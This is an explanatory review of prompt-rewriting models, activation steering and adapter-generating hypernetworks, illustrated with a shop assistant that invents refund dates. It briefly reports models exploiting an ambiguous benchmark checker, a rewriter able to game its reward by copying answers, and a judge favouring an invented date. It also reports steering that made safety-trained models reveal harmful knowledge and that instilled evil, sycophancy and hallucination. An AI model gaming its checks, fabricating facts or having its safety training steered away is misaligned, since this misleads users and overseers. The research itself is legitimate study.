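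A rewrite made for each request can be tailored to that request, unlike a shared prompt. Cheng and colleagues ran OPRO, the optimiser that learns from earlier prompts and their scores, on a set of summarisation tasks. Its final prompt included a line requesting the advantages and disadvantages of "this technique", which presumably suited a few texts and made the summaries of many others worse. But the shop's owner can read a shared prompt, test it on old conversations and correct it before it affects any customer, whereas nobody checks each new rewrite before the target model uses it.

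### BPO: learning from preferred and rejected answers

Cheng and colleagues began with 15,000 requests from four public datasets. Each request came with two answers, one of which people or GPT-4 had preferred. They gave ChatGPT the request and both answers, and asked it to describe how the answers differed and then revise the request to get answers like the preferred one. For example, if the preferred answer explained its steps and the rejected one didn't, the revised request might ask for an explanation. They also told ChatGPT to keep all the information in the original request and to make unsafe requests harmless.

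Filtering left about 14,000 pairs of original and revised requests. The researchers used them to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model with ordinary supervised learning.

The trained model receives only the request, so it has to predict what people would like in an answer that nobody has written yet. It most often made vague requests more specific or added requests for explanations, hints about what to cover, or words about safety. For instance, it turned "Tell Me About Harry Potter" into a request for a detailed overview of the franchise's origins, main characters, magical world and themes.

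GPT-4 served as the judge in tests of BPO, comparing each target model's answers to the original and rewritten requests on four test sets with 732 requests in total. The rewritten requests' win rate minus their loss rate, averaged over the four sets, was 22.0 percentage points for gpt-3.5-turbo, 10.1 for gpt-4 and 8.8 for claude-2. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the rewritten requests won about 54% of comparisons and lost 32%, with the rest tied.

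Most of gpt-4's average gain came from Dolly Eval, a set of 200 requests written by people. The gain was 28 points on that set, but only about 4 points on average across the other three. Scores from Claude, the second judge, followed a similar pattern.

The important part of the method seems to be the data on which answers people prefer. When Cheng and colleagues asked gpt-3.5-turbo to improve each request without example answers to compare, the gain for the same target model fell from 22.0 points to 4.6. On one test set, those rewrites led to worse answers than the original requests did.

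### BPO against fine-tuning on preferences

BPO applies preference training to the rewriting model instead of the target. For comparison, Cheng and colleagues trained Vicuna, an open chat model, directly on preferences with PPO and with DPO. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm, and they used it with a reward model trained on human preferences. DPO skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

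With GPT-4 as the judge, Vicuna with BPO beat Vicuna with PPO by 13.8 points at 7 billion parameters and 7.9 at 13 billion. Against DPO, BPO led by only 0.2 and 0.9 points, which is a tie. Even that lead depends on weighting the smallest test set (80 requests) the same as the largest (252). If every request counts equally, DPO leads by about 2.5 points at 7 billion and 1 point at 13 billion. The paper's claim that BPO can outperform both methods is therefore fair for PPO but not for DPO.

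Combining BPO's prompt rewriting with DPO fine-tuning did better than either method alone. DPO improved the original Vicuna models by 20.4 and 18.1 points, and the two methods together improved them by 29.1 and 32.9. Rewriting seems to add to the gains from fine-tuning here, perhaps because a better-trained model still benefits from a clearer request.

Better requests can also improve fine-tuning data. The researchers used BPO to rewrite the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a fine-tuning dataset, and had an OpenAI model answer them again. Llama models trained on 1,000 of the new examples beat models trained on all 52,000 originals, by 22.4 points at 7 billion parameters and 36.5 at 13 billion.

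### What the judges may be rewarding

All these gains depend on language models' judgments. Cheng and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers and told GPT-4 to ignore length, and they cite studies in which strong models' judgments agreed well with people's. But they also told GPT-4 to consider depth and level of detail, and many of BPO's rewrites include requests for both. GPT-4 also supplied the preferences for about a third of the training pairs, so the rewriting model may partly have learned GPT-4's preferences.

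This matters to the shop's owner because a judge that favors detailed replies could choose the wrong one. "Your refund will arrive on Thursday, once the bank has processed it" sounds more helpful than "I can't see a date for that refund", even if the date is invented. Unless the judge checks the order record, it may choose the reply with the invented date.

A more practical weakness of BPO is that, in summarisation tasks, it tended to change the passage to be summarised as well as the instruction. If the shop used BPO, the owner should therefore give it only the customer's message and pass the order record to the assistant separately.

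### P-Aligner: searching for the rewrite

ChatGPT revised each BPO training request in a single step, without testing whether the new version led to better answers. Song and colleagues replaced that step with a search. They listed principles for improving a request, such as asking for more clarity, adding background, using a politer tone or encouraging objective facts. Starting from the original request, GPT-4 applies one principle at a time, and each new version becomes a branch of a tree.

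To score a version xᵢ, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model writes three answers to it, and a reward model R judges them:

rᵢ = (1/3) Σ R(x₀, y), summed over the three answers y.

R judges each answer against the original request x₀, so a version that changes the subject should score badly even if its answers are good. The search then continues from the version with the highest value of

Q + c √(log V / v).

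Here Q averages a version's own score with the Q values of the versions made from it, v counts how often the search has visited it, and V counts visits to its parent. The second term favours versions that the search has rarely tried, and c, set to 0.1, controls how strongly. In a made-up example where the parent has had five visits, a version with Q = 0.12 and four visits gets a total of about 0.18, while one with Q = 0.10 and one visit gets about 0.23. The search continues from the second version, although its Q is lower.

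Song and colleagues ran this search for 10,000 requests and kept the best and worst rewrite of each. They used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to favour the best rewrites. The trained model rewrites a request in about 108 milliseconds without searching. The search with GPT-4 takes 5.3 seconds.

In tests on the same four sets, GPT-4-turbo's answers beat GPT-4o's 7% of the time with the original requests, 22% with BPO and 58% with P-Aligner. Most of P-Aligner's gain came from the search. When the researchers trained it on data from searches with only two steps, the win rate fell to 23%, about the same as with BPO.

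Some of this large gain probably comes from style. One test question was "Who was the lead singer for the band Aerosmith?" BPO left it unchanged, and the target, a Gemma model, answered in one sentence. P-Aligner turned it into a polite request for information about the vocalist of "the renowned American rock band". The model again named Steven Tyler, but added a paragraph about his raspy voice and flamboyant stage presence. A reward model or judge may well score the longer answer higher, even though the shorter one gave the person everything they asked for.

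### Rewarding the result

A developer who can score the target's final output can train an advisor model without example rewrites. Asawa and colleagues have the advisor write several pieces of advice for the same request. They run the target with each one and use the scores as rewards to train the advisor with GRPO. The target can be a commercial model because training needs only its output. In one version, the target first makes an attempt, the advisor comments on it, and the target tries again.

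An untrained advisor can make the model it advises less accurate. On a benchmark of tax calculations, GPT-4.1 mini was right 64.8% of the time alone and 52.0% with an untrained advisor. Training the advisor raised accuracy to 76.8%. GEPA, starting from the same setup with an advisor, reached only 58.4%.

Training an advisor requires many calls to the target model. With 200 examples, 20 passes through them and eight pieces of advice each time, it takes 32,000 calls, which Asawa and colleagues estimate would cost thousands of dollars with a leading model. They therefore trained advisors with cheaper models and then used them with stronger ones. The tax advisor raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%, although the test had only 25 tax profiles. Another advisor, for programming tasks, cut the average number of steps Gemini 3 Pro needed by 17%, from 31.7 to 26.3, without reducing the share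 of tasks it solved. The paper's abstract gives a figure of 24.6%, which matches the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheaper model used in training.

The advisors were most useful when the target lacked information. In one test, each named user secretly preferred reviews of a certain length, and the advisor learned these preferences from scores alone. Across three tests of this kind, GPT-5 scored between 40% and 60% without an advisor and at least 85% with one. GEPA barely helped, which fits the earlier finding that it does poorly when its only feedback is a number. But if the owner already knows what her customers prefer, she can write it in the prompt.

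Training the target model directly still works better than using an advisor, when a developer can do it. On translation from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 31.2 alone, 39.0 with a trained advisor and 42.4 after reinforcement learning on its own weights. The advisor achieved about 70% of the gain from direct training.

Liu and colleagues also reward the outcome, but in Prompt-R1 the rewriting model writes the answer. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model sends a question to the target, reads the reply, asks a follow-up and finally answers. It earns credit for the answer only if it has kept to the required format throughout. The credit is the overlap with the correct answer:

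F1 = 2 × (words in common) / (words in its answer + words in the correct answer).

If the correct answer is "14 March" and the model writes "on 14 March", it gets 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8.

With GPT-4o-mini as the target, the share of exact answers on six question sets rose from 34.9% to 44.0%. But GPT-4o-mini reached 39.6% without a second model when it was asked to reason step by step. Some of the remaining gain comes from the small model's own ability. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the trained small model scored 95.3% without the target's help and 97.7% with it. On PopQA, which asks for facts, it scored 8.6% without help and 28.1% with it, so the target supplied most of the knowledge on that set.

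### RLPE: one prompt from ten attempts

RLPE combines a reward for results with a prompt that the target can reuse. Its rewriting model is a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, and its target during training is gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The rewriting model receives ten of the target's attempts at a task, each with the question, the target's reasoning and reply, an automatic checker's verdict and a correct answer. It then writes a system prompt and a template that software fills in with each question.

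Training runs the target again on the same ten questions with the new prompt u. The reward is the share of correct replies:

R(u) = (1/10) Σᵢ r(xᵢ, yᵢ), with yᵢ ~ p_θ(· | u, xᵢ).

GRPO then compares eight prompts written from the same ten attempts. Over a full run, the model writes 12,800 prompts, so the target must produce roughly 128,000 replies. Each run took 9 to 14 hours on five high-end graphics processors.

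The rewriting model could exploit its reward by copying answers into the prompt, because it receives the correct answers to the same ten questions that determine the reward. Lumer and colleagues found many such answers in a prompt that GEPA had optimised. But copied answers wouldn't help on the test questions, and RLPE's prompts did well on those, so the model must have learned something more general.

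Singhal and colleagues trained a separate rewriting model for each of three benchmarks: Enigmata (puzzles), BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH, difficult reasoning problems) and PlanBench (plans for stacking blocks). They compared these models with leading commercial models that received the same instructions and number of attempts (ten). Each score is the target model's average accuracy across ten prompts from one prompt-writing model. The first two columns are calculated from the researchers' reported gains.

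| Benchmark | Basic prompt | Untrained 9B model | RLPE | gpt-5.6-sol | claude-opus-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enigmata | 0.348 | 0.403 | 0.516 | 0.448 | 0.414 |
| BBEH | 0.153 | 0.197 | 0.275 | 0.230 | 0.222 |
| PlanBench | 0.052 | 0.223 | 0.466 | 0.435 | 0.581 |

RLPE's prompts also beat GEPA's on Enigmata and BBEH, even though GEPA could choose its best prompt using a large validation set. GEPA reached 0.508 on PlanBench. A small trained model can therefore write better prompts than much larger untrained ones, at least for the kind of task and the target model it trained with.

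The PlanBench comparison is less favourable to RLPE than it appears in the table. The task used in training accepted any valid plan, however long. Both commercial models exploited this by writing prompts that instructed the target to put every block on the table and then rebuild the stacks. Singhal and colleagues noticed the ambiguity only after training, and switched the evaluation to a version that accepts only the shortest plans. On the original task, RLPE scored about 0.63, behind gpt-5.6-sol at 0.67 and claude-opus-5 at 0.78.

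### Revising prompts and changing the target

People revise prompts more often than they write new ones, so the researchers also asked each model to improve the untrained model's ten prompts. On Enigmata, RLPE's revisions raised accuracy by 9.6 points, compared with 2.8 for gpt-5.6-sol and 2.0 for claude-opus-5. On BBEH, the gains for all three were between 4.2 and 4.7 points.

When RLPE revised existing prompts, it may mostly have replaced them with its usual kind of prompt. This is a simpler explanation than the one Singhal and colleagues give, that revision is a skill that emerged without training. The revised prompts reached about 0.50 on Enigmata and 0.24 on BBEH, slightly below what RLPE achieved when it wrote prompts from scratch. When it revised its own prompts, it gained less than three points on any benchmark.

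The transfer results are mixed. The researchers gave the Enigmata-trained model ten attempts by each of five new targets and had it write new prompts for them:

| New target | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | +12.3 |
| gpt-5-nano | +1.2 |
| claude-haiku-4-5 | −1.7 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | −2.7 |
| gemma-4-26b | −3.4 |

The large gain is for a bigger model from the same family as the original target. For gpt-5-nano, the best of the ten prompts gained 8.5 points, but the researchers identified it by its test score. An owner would have to test the prompts on her own conversations to find the good one.

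Transfer to a new task worked better. On JustLogic, a set of deduction problems that none of the three rewriting models had trained on, their prompts scored between 0.530 and 0.544, compared with 0.484 for the basic prompt. But gpt-5.6-sol reached 0.596 and GEPA 0.655, so an ordinary prompt optimiser was the better choice for an unfamiliar task with enough examples.

All three authors work at one company, Distyl AI, and no outside group has yet published a replication. Every benchmark has an automatic checker, and automatic checking suits puzzles better than customer service. Training used only questions that the target had answered correctly more often with good prompts than with poor ones. This didn't inflate the scores, because the test questions were unfiltered, but the researchers needed some good prompts before they could train a model to write them.

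The most important limitation is probably that the target ran at low reasoning effort, so it thought only briefly before answering. The researchers chose benchmarks on which more effort helped considerably, because they believe prompts work mostly by guiding reasoning. One of RLPE's prompts contains instructions not to guess, to work through every step and to check the result. Raising the effort setting might produce much of the same gain. In the transfer test, claude-haiku-4-5 had a large reasoning budget, and the new prompts made it slightly worse.

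### The lamp question under each design

Suppose a customer writes "when is my lamp refund coming", and the order record has no refund date. These invented examples illustrate what each kind of system might write:

| System | Invented example |
|---|---|
| BPO | "When will the refund for my returned lamp arrive? Please give a detailed answer that covers each step of the refund process and the expected dates." |
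| P-Aligner | "Could you kindly tell me when the refund for my returned lamp will arrive? Please give only confirmed facts." |
| Advisor Models | "The order record has no refund date. Say so first, then offer to ask the returns team." |
| Prompt-R1 | "List every date in this order record and what it refers to." The small model then reads the list and writes the reply to the customer itself. |
| A writer that receives only a task description, such as PRL | "You are a polite shop assistant. Answer questions about orders accurately." |
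| RLPE | "Before you give a date, find it in the order record. If it is not there, say so and do not estimate. Answer other questions as usual." |

The BPO version could make the problem worse, because it asks for dates that don't exist. The advice is the most specific, but a second model has to read every order correctly to produce it. The owner could have written RLPE's rule herself after reading ten bad replies. Training a model to write it would make sense for a company that needs prompts for hundreds of tasks, but hardly for one shop.

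### Do stronger models still need rewritten prompts?

If better models understand vague requests better, rewriting should gradually become unnecessary. Several of these experiments used the same method on a weaker and a stronger target. The gains below are in points and are comparable only within a row:

| Method and task | Weaker target | Stronger target |
|---|---|---|
| BPO, general requests | gpt-3.5-turbo: +22.0 | gpt-4: +10.1 |
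| BPO, general requests | Llama 2 chat 7B: +17.4 | Llama 2 chat 70B: +16.8 |
| Advisor Models, Kalamang translation | GPT-4o mini: +12.7 | GPT-5: +1.6 |
| Advisor Models, tax calculations | GPT-4.1 mini: +12.0 | GPT-5.2: +18.4 |
| RLPE, Enigmata | gpt-oss-20b: +16.8 | gpt-oss-120b: +12.3 |

The translation result is the clearest evidence that rewriting can become unnecessary. GPT-5 alone scored 46.2, not far below the human expert's 51.6, so it had little left to gain. Liu and colleagues likewise found that Prompt-R1 helped least on tasks where the target already did well. Even with a weaker target, GPT-4o mini, a trained advisor did not significantly improve results on a standard set of mathematics problems. Asawa and colleagues conclude that an advisor is useful only if it can learn something the target doesn't already know.

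How much a prompt-writing model helps depends on the quality of the original request as well as the strength of the target model. P-Aligner helped less on ArenaHard, a benchmark whose requests are more specific. Song and colleagues report an average gain over BPO of 28.35 points for GPT-4-turbo, but the gains on the other four benchmarks average about 35. If 28.35 is a plain average over all five benchmarks, the gain on ArenaHard was only about one point.

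In the tax result, by contrast, the stronger model gained more from the same advisor. Without advice, GPT-5.2 was only slightly more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini, so general ability had evidently not solved the problem. The stronger model may have gained more because it followed the advice better. The limits of general ability are even clearer with hidden preferences, because ability alone doesn't let a model determine how long a review a particular customer wants.

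So rewriting that only makes a request clearer or more detailed will probably matter less as models improve. Rewriting that supplies missing information, or corrects a mistake that a model keeps making, should remain useful for longer. But there is little evidence about the strongest models. The most capable target models in these experiments were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025. Singhal and colleagues used newer models, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5, only to write prompts, and didn't test whether a trained prompt writer could improve those models' answers.

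## Can a request be turned into activations, biases or weights?

A rewriting model can steer the target model only through text. Jones also expected intermediary models that return activations or biases, which change the target's internal numbers directly. Researchers can also do this by hand with just a subtraction, without a second model.

### Subtracting one text from another

Suppose the shop's owner runs the assistant on her own machines. She gives it two short texts, "I check every record" and "I make things up", and saves the activations that each produces at one layer. The difference between them is a steering vector:

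v = h(sober text) − h(fanciful text).

While the assistant answers a customer, the software adds a multiple of v at the same layer, so that h becomes h + αv. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025) introduced this method, called activation addition, using pairs of texts as short as "Love" and "Hate".

For a worked example, take made-up activations of only two numbers, (a, b). The sober text gives (1.5, 2) and the fanciful text gives (0.5, 2), so v = (1, 0). On the lamp question the activations are (0, 1), and steering changes them to (α, 1). Suppose the network scores "Your" as −a, "I" as a − 1.25b, the word "record" as 3a − 7b, and all other tokens together as −1.95b. "record" responds strongly to a because it appeared in the sober text. The probabilities are again proportional to the exponentials of the scores:

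| α | "Your" | "I" | "record" | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.20 | under 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 4 | under 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.90 | under 0.01 |

At α = 2 the assistant will probably start the honest reply. At α = 4 it will probably start with "record", and it may go on repeating that word if the software keeps adding the vector. A larger α always favours the token whose score rises fastest, however unlikely that token was at first. A negative α has the opposite effect, and at −1 the probability of "Your" is 0.92.

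Adding the same vector αv to a layer's output at every position has the same effect as changing the layer's bias, because Wx + b becomes Wx + (b + αv). Activation addition, however, changes only the first few positions, and later tokens pick up the change through attention, much as they pick up a prompt. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) shows that, for a single attention head with everything else fixed, changing one token's activations can exactly reproduce the effect of adding a token to the prompt.

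The early results were mixed. A vector made from the word "weddings" and a blank space got GPT-2-XL, an old base model, to write about weddings more than 90% of the time, compared with about 2% without it. In another test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to continue positive film reviews in a negative tone. It succeeded in 39.5% of cases with steering, 26.5% with a prompt and 20.7% with neither. But steering made the text less natural. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose from 17.2 to 29.2 with steering, compared with 17.9 with the prompt. On a large set of unrelated factual questions, steering made almost no difference.

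*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* also argues that steering can produce text that prompting is unlikely to produce. Suppose a model has learned to imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians, but its training data contained no eloquent mathematical prose. If the model predicts accurately, it will give such prose a low probability after any prompt. Someone who can change the activations might be able to activate both skills at once. The argument depends on the two skills combining sensibly inside the network, and the experiments didn't test a case like this.

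### AxBench

Researchers have since found many ways to compute v, and for a while they tested them on a few narrow tasks. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared twelve methods in *AxBench*, using two instruction-tuned models from Google's Gemma 2 family, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They intervened at two layers of each model, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, came from the labels of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many directions, each ideally representing one concept.

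For each concept, the methods that needed training could learn from 72 replies that contained it, written by GPT-4o mini, and 72 that did not. Wu and colleagues then gave the steered model ten ordinary instructions. A language model rated each reply from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

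or 0 if any rating is 0. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, whereas a fluent, relevant reply that leaves out the concept gets nothing. For steering vectors, the researchers tried 14 strengths, chose the best one for each concept on half of the instructions and reported the score on the other half. These are the results for layer 20:

| Method | How it works | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Another language model turns the concept into an instruction | 0.731 | 1.075 |
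| LoReFT | Trains a low-rank change to the activations | 0.722 | 0.777 |
| Full fine-tuning | Trains all the weights (first 20 concepts only) | 0.714 | not tested |
| LoRA | Trains an adapter | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one vector to detect the concept and to steer | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Difference in means | Subtracts average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.178 | 0.322 |
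| Sparse autoencoder | Uses the autoencoder's own direction | 0.151 | 0.191 |

In the best method, a second language model wrote the prompts, in effect acting as a rewriting model without being trained for it. Only this method gained much from the larger target model. Steering vectors may therefore perform even worse relative to prompts on today's assistants, though this comparison didn't test any of those assistants.

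Difference in means, a version of activation addition that uses many examples, was among the best methods for detecting a concept. It scored 0.94 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. So a direction that detects a concept well can still be a poor direction to push in. Pushing harder didn't solve the problem, because with every method a larger α made the model follow its instructions less well, as in the example with "record".

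AxBench suits prompts in one respect, because most of its labels describe words or topics, and the easiest way to get a model to mention a bridge is to ask it to. The shop's owner wants the assistant to stop doing something, which may be harder to achieve by asking. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also disputes the lower part of the ranking, arguing that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. But the review of earlier comparisons in *One Token Can Be Enough* describes prompting as a strong baseline, often with a better balance between strength of effect and text quality.

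### Copying what a prompt does inside the model

If prompts steer better than vectors do, one can look at what a prompt does to the activations and copy it. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, had a model write a reply y′ after a prompt x′ that contained an instruction. They then ran the same reply through the model again after the plain prompt x, without the instruction, and subtracted the activations at each token i:

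Δᵢ = hᵢ(x′, y′) − hᵢ(x, y′).

Δᵢ is the push that the instruction gives at that token. An ordinary steering vector gives every token the same push, but the push from the prompts was strong at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could have continued in different ways, and close to zero at many other tokens. In the lamp reply, it would presumably be strong at the choice between "Your" and "I" and weak in the middle of "refund".

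Heyman and Vandeputte's method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), keeps a single direction z and lets the activations determine how far to move along it:

h becomes h + α λ(h) z, with λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b).

Training finds z, w and b by making the steered activations match those the prompt produced. PSR adds 2αz at a token where w·h + b is 2, and nothing where it is −1. In the persona tests, the researchers trained only on coherent replies in which the instruction had worked, so PSR could in principle become more reliable than the prompt it copies.

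They first tried to give models three traits: evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination. Stronger steering usually makes text less coherent, so they set each method's strength to match the coherence of the prompted replies. These scores, out of 100, show how strongly the trait appeared:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
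| Constant vector trained to match the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| PSR, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors trained to match the prompt, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| PSR, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

PSR at every layer beat the prompt on all three models, though only narrowly on the two Llama models. But most of the improvement over older methods came from training the vectors to imitate a prompt and from intervening at every layer. Varying the strength helped a lot at a single layer but hardly at all when every layer had its own vector. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest this is because later layers partly redirect a constant intervention to the tokens where it is needed.

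A harder test used twelve kinds of formatting instruction from IFEval, a benchmark whose rules a program can check. With the best version of PSR at every layer, four models followed 69.0%, 68.7%, 61.1% and 71.9% of instructions. With prompts, they followed 72.5%, 66.8%, 61.8% and 85.7%. One reason PSR did worse on most of them is that five of the twelve kinds specify a detail, such as the number of sections, and a single direction for "use sections" can't distinguish two sections from three. Without those five kinds, PSR beat the prompt on three of the four models. For several other instructions, training barely brought the activations closer to the prompt's, so one direction was evidently too simple for them as well.

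Using both methods together worked best. With a prompt and single-layer PSR, between 83% and 93% of instructions were followed, 7 to 24 points more than with the prompt alone, but coherence fell by up to six points. The combination is close to Jones's original description, in which the activations or biases prime a model "for further prompting".

On AxBench, PSR at every layer scored 0.871 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1.120 on the larger one, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. The comparison favors PSR, which learned each concept from 72 replies written by a stronger model, while the prompt had no such examples. On the smaller model, PSR's replies were also noticeably less relevant to the user's instruction. Even so, steering has closed the gap with prompting for single, simple instructions. On the conference page for *Steer Like the LLM*, the researchers say that PSR doesn't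 yet handle full system prompts and so can't simply replace them.

The owner would need a separate PSR for each instruction, with its own training data. To learn to stop invented dates, PSR needs a prompt that already does so reliably, and once the owner has that prompt, she may have little reason to replace it.

### From a request to a steering vector

An intermediary model can remove that separate training. Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSteer*, trained a hypernetwork that reads a request s, such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax", and returns a steering vector. In the best version it also reads the user's message x and the target's activations on that message:

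Δ = H(s, x), and h becomes h + Δ.

The hypernetwork starts as a copy of the target model with its last layers removed. During training, the software adds Δ to the target at one layer and measures the probability the target assigns to a reply that answers the message well and satisfies the request. The optimiser then changes only the hypernetwork. Training used about 16,000 requests, each with 72 messages, all from AxBench.

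| Method | 2B model, requests used in training | 2B model, new requests | 9B model, requests used in training | 9B model, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer, from the request alone | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, from the request, message and activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

HyperSteer performs on par with prompting, as Sun and colleagues write, but only on requests from its training data. On new requests, which an intermediary model is meant to handle, it achieved 80% of the prompts' score on the smaller model and 86% on the larger. It still outperformed ReFT-r1, which was trained on each concept separately. Its performance on new requests also rose by roughly the same amount with every doubling of the training set, so more data might narrow the gap further.

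HyperSteer did much worse when it wasn't given the user's message. The vector that makes a model write in C++ syntax presumably depends on what the user has asked, so a single fixed vector for each steering request is a compromise between all the possible messages. The better version computes a new vector for each message, which means nobody can test its changes in advance. A rewriting model that runs on every message has the same problem.

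### From a description to an adapter

A hypernetwork can also produce weight changes. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-LoRA*, trained one that receives a written description of a task t and returns the two thin matrices of a low-rank adapter for each chosen layer. In the notation of *PRISP* (2026), which builds on this method,

{(A_l, B_l) for every layer l} = H_ψ(t).

The owner could type "Answer customers' questions about orders, using only what the record contains" and have an adapter moments later, without collecting any example conversations.

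Charakorn and colleagues trained the hypernetwork in two ways. In the first, it learned to reproduce existing adapters for known tasks. In the second, they loaded each generated adapter into the target model and trained the hypernetwork to make the correct answers more likely. The first method preserved the adapters' benchmark performance and is useful mainly for storing many adapters in one network. For tasks outside the training set, they report results for the second method, and these results improved as the number of training tasks increased. A workshop version, *Instant Transformer Adaption via HyperLoRA* (2024), already claimed generalisation to "entirely unseen tasks". But a description as short as the owner's leaves most of the details open, so the hypernetwork has to fill them in with whatever usually accompanied similar descriptions in training.

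Later systems apply the idea to written skills, which are longer instructions that tell an AI agent how to do a type of job. *Parametric Skills* (2026) keeps the target model fixed and trains the hypernetwork on records of agents that used skills to solve software tasks. *LatentSkill* (2026) covers agents more generally and can adjust a skill's strength by multiplying the generated adapter by a larger or smaller number. In *vSFT* (2026), a supervisor gives an agent written feedback while it works, and a hypernetwork turns the feedback into weight changes. The written version stays available, so a person can edit it and generate the adapter again.

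### From a document to an adapter

The best-documented successor starts from a whole document. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, wanted a model to answer questions about a text c that is no longer in its prompt. Ordinarily, a developer could do this by context distillation. The developer generates questions about the text, lets the model answer them with the text in front of it, and then trains an adapter until the model gives the same answers without the text. Doc-to-LoRA's hypernetwork learns to do all of this in a single step. Its training minimises the average of

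KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_{θ+H(c)}(y | x) )

over many documents, questions x and answers y. The distribution on the left belongs to the model that can read the document, and the one on the right to the same model with only the generated adapter.

To produce the adapter, Charakorn and colleagues run the document through the target model and save its activations at each layer. The hypernetwork, which has 309 million trainable parameters, then condenses these activations into a rank-8 adapter. It splits a longer document into pieces and stacks the resulting adapters, so the total rank grows with the document's length.

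On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test whose passages the hypernetwork had never seen, the adapted 2-billion-parameter Gemma model achieved 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt. On two similar tests, the figures were about 66% and 91%. In a smaller experiment on 100 SQuAD questions, Doc-to-LoRA achieved 87% in less than a second, while context distillation with 100 generated questions achieved 65% in more than ten minutes. Text-to-LoRA also produced its adapters immediately, but they captured little from the documents because it had trained on much narrower data.

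The hypernetwork can handle some inputs very unlike its training data. A version trained to recover a four-digit number from texts of up to 256 tokens still worked almost perfectly at 40,000 tokens, five times what the target model can read at once. In another experiment, Charakorn and colleagues replaced the model that reads the document with one that also processes images. The text-only target then chose the right label out of ten for 75% of photographs, although the hypernetwork had trained only on text. This doesn't show that adapters can do more than prompts can, since somebody could also have described each photograph in words.

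In another test, the researchers put the passage in the prompt and gave the question to the hypernetwork. The model's replies contained 59% of the words in the correct answer, but only 4% of the words in its replies belonged to that answer. The adapter had conveyed the subject of the question but not the need for a short reply. Charakorn and colleagues suggest that the method could turn standing instructions such as safety prompts into adapters, but after this result the owner shouldn't assume that an adapter made from her rule about dates will make the model follow it.

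An adapter can also affect answers that have nothing to do with the document. In the shop's case, an adapter made from the returns policy could change how the assistant answers a question about delivery times. The training questions were about the documents, and Charakorn and colleagues think the hypernetwork may have learned to treat every later question as if it were too. *Doc-to-Atom* (2026) reports that earlier methods of this kind interfere with irrelevant questions and recall long texts less well, and proposes splitting a document into separate units of memory instead.

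*Internalizer* (2026) extends the approach to DeepSeek v4 Flash, a 284-billion-parameter model about twenty times larger than any earlier target. With an adapter made from an unseen document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted 84.9% of the document's tokens correctly, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. The model received the true preceding tokens at each step, so this measures how much of the text the adapter stores. It doesn't test whether the model can reason with that text.

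### Steering with a question and an answer

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained a model, called a decoder, to answer questions about the activations of another model, the target. To make the training data, they put an instruction such as "Imagine you are a pirate" before an ordinary question, recorded the target's activations, and had an OpenAI model write questions and answers about how the target would behave. One of these questions is how the assistant will speak, and the answer is "Like a pirate". They often hid the instruction's activations from the decoder, which could otherwise have copied the answer from them. The dataset has 16,732 items, and the decoder is a fine-tuned copy of the target, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

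The same decoder can steer. The owner would write a question with the answer she wants, such as "Will the assistant give a date that is not in the record?" and "No". An optimiser then works out which change to the activations h would make the decoder more likely to give that answer, and repeats the step

h_new = h + η ∇_h log q(answer | h, question),

where q is the decoder's probability and η the step size. In practice, Pan and colleagues carried the gradient further back and changed the target's weights. Their method therefore amounts to fine-tuning without any example replies, with the decoder's opinion as the training signal.

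They report that it was the only technique they tried that significantly reduced the influence of stereotypes on a model's predictions. It also produced behaviours absent from the decoder's training. For instance, it made a model act as if it were obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge, and got safety-trained models to reveal harmful knowledge. Unlike a hypernetwork, the decoder needs a new round of optimisation for each request. The optimiser could also find changes that alter the decoder's answer more than the assistant's behaviour, so the owner would still have to check the replies.

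### Compared with a rewritten prompt

| System | Input | Output | Training signal | Access to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting model | A request or scored attempts | Text | Preferred rewrites, or the target's scores | Its replies |
| HyperSteer | A request and a message | A vector for one layer | Replies that satisfy the request | Activations, and gradients in training |
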